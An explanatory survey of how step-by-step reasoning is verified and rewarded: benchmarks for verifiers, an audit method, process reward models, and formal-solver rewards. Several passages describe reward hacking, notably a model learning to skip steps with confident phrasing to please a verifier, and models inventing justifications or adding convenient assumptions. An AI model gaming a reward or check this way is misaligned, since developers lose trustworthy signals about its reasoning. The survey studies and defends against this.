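*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton et al., 2024) describes REVEAL, an early collection of this kind that covers general knowledge as well as logic. Five annotators labeled each step in 1,002 model-written answers by whether it was relevant, whether a Wikipedia passage supported it, and whether it followed from earlier steps. They also wrote down their reasons. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three annotators agreed on, so the researchers put these answers in a separate set.

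Verifiers at the time were strongly biased towards judging steps logically correct. Language models scored above 85 out of 100 at recognizing correct inferences but only about 33 to 47 at recognizing incorrect ones.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler label for 3,400 mathematical solutions. Annotators marked the earliest wrong step or declared the whole solution correct. This avoids disputes about how to label later steps that build on an error.

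Getting three matching labels took up to five annotators with doctoral-level training, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. The remaining solutions may therefore be easier to check than those in real work.

Other collections use different rules for marking errors, which affects the scores. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Kong and colleagues object that the first error may be a trivial slip, so their experts marked the first fatal error separately from errors that are easy to fix.

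A verifier can also reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats as a separate type of failure. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore reports both binary accuracy, which counts right verdicts on whole proofs, and exact accuracy, which also requires the right location for the first error. The difference can be large. Pandit and colleagues scored the same set of GPT-5 step labels at 89.5 for deciding whether a solution was entirely correct and 75.7 for finding the first error.

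A verifier can locate an error correctly but misidentify what is wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model first summarize the known error, such as a missing condition or a false statement, in one sentence. A reported error counts only if it matches the one in that summary.

A verifier is better judged by two rates, the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of flawed steps it catches, because a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that it accepts nearly everything. Hard2Verify has 1,860 steps from solutions by three leading models of 2025, and 58% of the steps are correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would be 58% accurate. GPT-4.1 did little better. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the flawed ones. Balanced F1, the summary score used earlier, is low if either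 rate is low, so a verifier like this scores poorly on it.

Kong and colleagues' results show why both rates are still worth reporting for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, nearly always because it was too strict about matters like notation or steps that mathematicians usually leave out.

A verifier's accuracy can drop sharply outside its training domain, so it needs testing there too. On ProcessBench, the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on school mathematics but 21.0 on the hardest olympiad problems. The researchers had set its pass mark using the school problems. A model trained on human step labels fell less, from 68.2 to 44.3. Hard2Verify is harder still, with newer problems and more capable solution writers. In finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench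 but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

**The prompt needs testing as well as the model.** Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models the same olympiad proofs with three different sets of instructions. A strict step-by-step prompt made the models reject many more correct proofs. It also lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones, by 27.3%. When asked about the same proof three times, the smaller models gave differing verdicts more often than the larger ones.

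The researchers found that a verifier can accept a faulty proof as well as invent a fault. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B identified that a proof lacked a justification, made one up and accepted the proof. A different prompt made use of this behavior by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

### Turning judgements into scores

Many systems use a verifier to choose among several attempts, and for that they need scores that can separate close candidates. If a model rates each attempt from 1 to 5, two attempts often get the same number. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead use the probabilities behind the number. Before it writes a rating, the model assigns a probability to each possible one, and their average is

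score = Σ p(g) × g, summed over all ratings g.

Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3. That attempt scores 4.5. Another attempt with a 90% chance of a 5 and 10% of a 4 scores 4.9. An ordinary judge would report the most likely rating, 5, for both.

Kwok and colleagues use 20 rating levels, repeat each evaluation, and average over three narrower questions. For software tasks, the questions are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and tested the method on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. Ordinary ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. The successful attempt received the higher averaged score 74.7% of the time with one evaluation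 and 77.5% with sixteen. Using all three questions gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them.

Finer scores produce fewer ties, but they can still favour the wrong attempt. In one example, the researchers compared the same two attempts 100 times. Ordinary ratings favoured the right attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never favoured the wrong one. The 20-level scores favoured the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If a system breaks ties at random, the finer scores raise its accuracy from about 56% to 77%. If it sends ties to a person, the ordinary ratings have an advantage, because their ties mark the comparisons where the model couldn't separate the two attempts.

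The researchers also had the method choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect verifier would have raised it to 92.1%. Repeating the evaluation can't correct the cases where the verifier makes the same mistake every time. The verifier's score isn't the probability that an attempt is correct, and the method doesn't check the verifier's reasons.

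### A small audit

Published scores may not apply to a particular verifier, prompt and type of question, but anyone who can recognize errors in the reasoning can run a basic audit:

1. **Fix the set-up.** Choose the model, prompt and pass mark before looking at any results.
2. **Collect traces from real use.** Take only one per question, since traces for the same question tend to share errors. Continue until there are 50 flawed and 50 correct ones.
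3. **Label them without seeing the verifier's output.** Two people independently mark the first serious error and describe it in a sentence. They discuss disagreements and set aside any trace they can't settle.
4. **Run the verifier.** Record "accepted", "rejected" and "no usable response" separately.
5. **Check the reasons.** For each flawed trace that the verifier rejected, decide whether it named the labelled error. For each correct one it rejected, look again, because the labellers may have missed a real fault.
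6. **Calculate each rate with a confidence interval.**

For a rate p measured on n traces, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here is an invented result:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces accepted | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Flawed traces rejected | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71–92% |
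| Flawed traces rejected for the right reason | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |

This verifier accepted 16% of flawed traces, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. By Bayes' rule, if half of all new traces are flawed, an accepted trace has about an 85% chance of being correct. That chance ranges from about 76% to 92% across the plausible false-acceptance rates.

A test with fifty flawed traces can identify a verifier that accepts nearly everything, but it is too small to choose between two good ones. Published tests can be even smaller. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an ordinary check of the whole proof caught 8 of 10 flawed proofs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49–94% for its detection rate. If another method caught all 10, its interval would be 72–100%. The two intervals overlap so much that the result would be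 only weak evidence that the second method is better.

Narrowing the interval for the invented verifier to about five points either side of 84% would take roughly 200 flawed traces. If labelling that many is too much work, it makes sense to focus on flawed traces first, since false acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections. A new model, prompt or type of question requires a new audit.

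## Training models on step-by-step verdicts

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts to train the model whose reasoning it checks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, each attempt earns a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier's errors matter more in training than in an audit, because training also makes the flaws the verifier misses more likely.

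### Rewarding answers or steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a reasoning trace for a school problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The first step correctly gets six masks a day. The second step contains the claim that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two to get the right answer, 12. Outcome supervision gives the trace full marks for its correct answer, while process supervision marks the second step wrong.

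A common way to train on outcomes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Yang and colleagues explain, it samples a group of responses to one question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight responses are right and each gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. The right responses then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every word of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A false step in a right response is therefore reinforced as much as the true steps around it.

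A process reward model can tell the steps apart. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. They show it a problem and a trace up to the end of step t, and it predicts the probability rₜ that the step is correct. With a label yₜ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces the loss

−Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)], summed over the labelled steps.

A correct step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being correct, and about 1.61 if the model assigns 0.2. Labels often stop at the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026).

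A process reward model is trained to evaluate each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, usually whether the final answer was right. Either can be used to pick the best of several solutions or to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Learning from human labels

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first broad comparison of the two approaches on written problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, either to imitate human-written solutions or to repeat whichever of its own solutions had reached the right answer. To train a process reward model, they had annotators mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Each system then chose among 96 solutions per problem:

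| Training | How the system chose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

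Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on step-by-step verdicts, but the reasoning behind them was worse. The last column is imprecise because the annotators checked only 200 right answers per system and often disagreed. In the last row, the rate is 0.5% if we count only answers where both annotators found a fault, and 6.5% if we count those where at least one did.

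The outcome reward model judged reasoning surprisingly well. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning can more easily lead to a good result.

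In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. They mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong answers that the current process reward model had scored highly, since each contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

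The finished process reward model, based on GPT-4, chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

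The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues saw similar final-answer accuracy with and without step labels because that study had few of them. Neither of Lightman's experiments trained the model that wrote the solutions, so the results show that step labels help in selecting solutions, but not whether they make a model reason better.

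### A learned estimate of the direct checks

A process reward model is trained to estimate what grounding and necessity checks test directly. It gives higher scores to steps that resemble those marked correct in its training data, without looking anything up or running a solver. It is fast because one pass over a solution can score every step, and it can also score informal steps that a solver can't process.

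A process reward model can also accept a wrong step that looks right. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution gave 1/6, based on five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The process reward model missed the error, which a program listing all 30 outcomes would have caught.

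*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting that a step is correct and checking it. Its method declares the input and output types of each operation in a program, then tests whether every step matches them. This test needs no step labels. It could reject a name where a date belongs, but it couldn't tell whether the date is right.

### Labels from sampled continuations

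Human step labels are expensive, especially for difficult subjects. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with labels that a program can produce for any problem with a known answer. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the program counts how many continuations reach that answer.

Suppose tickets cost £3 each, Maya buys four with a £20 note, and the question is how much change she gets. A solution begins, "The four tickets cost £12." A model continues from there eight times, and six continuations reach the right answer, £8. The step's soft label is

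6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

Its hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded.

The soft label estimates the chance of success from that point, which differs from the chance that the step is correct. If the solution had begun "The four tickets cost £13", and six of eight continuations had corrected the error, this false step would also get 0.75. On a hard problem, a correct step can get 0 because the model can't finish the solution. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors in these labels mainly to such limits in the model that writes the continuations.

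Hard labels, which count a step as correct if any continuation from it reaches the right answer, can also be wrong. Suppose the model samples eight continuations from a step, and each has an independent 10% chance of reaching the right answer. At least one will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A false step with those odds of recovery will therefore be labeled correct 57% of the time, and a true step in a hard problem with the same odds will be labeled wrong 43% of the time.

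*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the number of successful continuations also depends on chance, so repeating the sampling could give a different count. Even if each continuation has a 75% chance of success, exactly six of eight will succeed only 31% of the time.

For 160 steps from school problems, the hard labels matched human ones 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Agreement fell with more continuations, which give a false step more chances to pass. The labels were still useful for training. Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school mathematics and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Using an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

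The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models later compared three sources of labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a process reward model on each and tested it in two ways. One was finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, and the other was choosing among eight solutions to problems from seven collections:

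| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having far fewer training examples, but it was slightly worse at choosing answers. None of the three models chose answers better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Judging the models only by the answers they chose would have favored the one that was worst at finding errors.

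The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the sampled continuations and the language model agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data. A model trained on the remaining data found errors much better than the one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the language model's judgements.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

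DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the company's reasons:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.
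- The reward model needs retraining, which complicates the work.

DeepSeek instead used rules that checked the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the experimental version R1-Zero, trained with only these rewards, reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition. A large improvement in right answers therefore did not require step rewards. However, this improvement is little evidence of the quality of the reasoning, and training on outcomes alone can even make the written steps influence the answer less, as the puzzle experiments with Qwen2.5-3B showed.

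Judging steps is still difficult. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that search for documents before answering. Its researchers compared their step labels with those of leading models. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. They attribute the low agreement on reasoning steps to how subjective it is to decide whether a passage of reasoning adds something useful. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is rough.

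Rules for checking final answers also don't help with proofs, where the argument itself must be judged. Ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier writes out its analysis. *ScalePRM* (2025) likewise trains verifiers that give a reason for each step's verdict, and aims to do so without human labels or known answers. Written reasons answer part of DeepSeek's earlier objection because meta-verification can test them, but developers still need to keep improving the verifier as the model improves.

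### Rewards from formal checks

If a step can be written as a formula, a solver's verdict can replace the learned score. VeriCoT used such verdicts to choose training examples, and two methods from late 2026 use them as rewards during training.

**PROOF-R1 rewards each step that a solver accepts.** Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, train models on logic questions whose premises come in both English and formulas. For each step, the model must list the statements it uses, the conclusion as a formula, and the rule of logic that connects them. The solver Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. Only an accepted conclusion can support later steps. The rewards are:

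| Result for the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The step does not have the required form | 0 |
| The conclusion does not follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the named rule is wrong or the step makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

Some rules are harder to use than others, so the method subtracts from each step's reward the recent average for steps that name the same rule. If that average is 0.6, a step that passes every check gets +0.4 and one that doesn't follow gets −0.5.

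A second reward depends on the final answer, but it goes only to the steps that the answer relies on, so a true but unused step gets no credit for a right answer. The program finds the steps to reward by tracing the listed premises back from the conclusion.

The table compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. PRoSFI also uses formal checks, but combines them into one reward for the whole trace.

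| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also use the named rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 47.0% | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| GRPO | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| PRoSFI | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

PROOF-R1's largest gain was in naming the right rule, which its reward measures directly. The share of steps that follow logically was only about two percentage points higher than with GRPO. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, the other training methods already reached about 95% to 96% accuracy, so there was little room to improve. The share of steps that passed the rule check still rose, from 82.2% with GRPO to 94.4% with PROOF-R1.

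An experiment on the hardest questions removed each reward in turn. Without the solver's step rewards, Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the rule check fell from 90.2% to 57.7% and its accuracy from 92.6% to 90.3%. When credit for right answers went to every step instead of only the relevant ones, the pass rate was 85.7% and accuracy 89.6%.

**VeriLogic rewards separate arguments for each possible answer.** *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. The model argues for each possibility in turn and adds a Lean proof to the arguments for "true" and "false". Each argument earns its own reward for reaching the right verdict, for being consistent with the rest of the response and, if it includes a proof, for Lean accepting that proof. Training applies this reward only to the words of that argument. Another reward, for the final answer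 and the format, applies to the whole response. When the trained model answers a new question, it can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times.

Over six sets of questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 96.5% with VeriLogic, 92.7% with GRPO and 90.0% without extra training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 67.4%, 61.1% and 56.5%. A breakdown for Qwen3-8B shows how little of this came from the step-level rewards:

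| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions, no extra training | 80.7% |
| Questions translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| Translation and training on random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and GRPO | 92.7% |
| Translation and separate rewards for each argument | 93.7% |
| All of this, with proof repair | 96.5% |

Translating the questions helped most. Separate rewards added one percentage point to GRPO's score, while repair added almost three. Random rewards scored within a point of GRPO, so a comparison with the untrained model would have overstated how much the real rewards helped. The direction of the rewards still mattered, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the rewards given to the "true" and "false" arguments.

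Both methods avoid much of the difficulty of ordinary language. PROOF-R1 receives its premises as formulas, and VeriLogic's researchers kept only questions whose translations passed a Lean check.

### How the methods compare in 2026

These studies use different models and questions, so they don't produce a single ranking. The choice depends mainly on what someone can check:

| Source of the reward | What it measures | Where it fits | Main weakness |
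|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer matches | Mathematics and code with known results | Rewards right answers with bad reasoning |
| Human-labelled process reward model | How likely a person is to accept the step | Subjects with expert labellers | Expensive labels and weaker results on unfamiliar problems |
| Sampled continuations | Chance of reaching the known answer | Large sets of problems with answers | Confuses recovery with correctness |
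| Verifier with written analysis | Whether a model finds a fault | Proofs in ordinary language | Can invent or overlook faults |
| Solver or Lean | Whether the formula follows | Logic and formal mathematics | Depends on a faithful translation |

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes recent work that trains step verifiers on labels from formal tools instead of people. This could give a process reward model labels with fewer errors, but its verdicts on steps that the tools can't express would still be guesses.

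### How a model learns to satisfy an imperfect verifier

Suppose 10% of a model's traces skip a difficult step with a phrase such as "it clearly follows", and the rest justify the step properly. Because of the confident phrasing, the verifier gives the traces that skip the step a reward of 1, compared with 0.8 for the others. Training then makes the model skip the step more often, so its average reward rises while its reasoning gets worse.

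Many training methods limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty and Δ is the difference in reward, the best trade-off between the two satisfies

new odds of skipping = old odds × e^(Δ ÷ β).

With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the share of traces that skip the step rises from 10% to about 23%. With β = 0.05, it rises to about 86%. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit of a good one.

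The *Math-Shepherd* experiments show that a verifier can become less useful as the model it checks improves. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the solution whose steps a reward model scored highest gave the right answer on 37.3% of competition problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the same reward model's choices were right on 41.1% and the majority vote on 42.3%. The researchers think the original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved model. Step scores still beat the vote on the easier school problems.

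DeepSeek reports that models exploit learned rewards more as training goes on. It therefore limited R1's reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps for tasks without a reliable signal.

However, a short training run does not always lead to this exploitation. Uesato and colleagues trained their model against a process reward model for up to five rounds. Annotators then found flawed reasoning behind 3.8% of its correct answers, compared with 3.5% when the system used the reward model only to choose solutions, a difference well within measurement uncertainty.

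### Which safeguards have evidence

**Using a direct check where one exists** has some of the best support. PROOF-R1 rechecked 6,129 responses from the original, imitation-trained and PROOF-R1 versions of Qwen2.5-7B with three other proof tools and found identical pass rates, so the improvement was not a trick that worked only on Z3. In a sample of 2,000 steps, GPT-5.5 also accepted all 1,185 steps that the solver had accepted, without seeing the solver's verdicts or which model had written each step.

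A direct check can still reward a model for restating what it was told, because repeating a premise is a valid inference. PROOF-R1 discourages this by testing for progress and giving credit for the answer only to the steps it depends on. The premises are fixed, so the model also can't pass by adding a convenient assumption, as GPT-5 did in the Lean experiments on repair.

**A stronger verifier** also helps. In *Math-Shepherd*, a reward model with 70 billion parameters kept improving as it chose among more solutions, while one with 7 billion got worse. A small reward model judging a large model's solutions did worse than a majority vote.

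Cleaning the labels before training improves the verifier, as the Qwen team's filter showed. The evidence for retraining the verifier along the way is weaker. Lightman and colleagues tried it in a small experiment, but the process was unstable and did not improve the final reward model. Uesato and colleagues saw no significant benefit in early tests on models that had first learned from human-written solutions.

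None of these safeguards shows whether a particular training run has gone wrong. To find out, developers need a measure that the training doesn't use, such as the share of recent traces in which people find a fault. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. If the verifier's scores keep rising while the independent measure stalls or gets worse, the model is probably learning to score well without reasoning better, and developers should stop the run or return to an earlier version.
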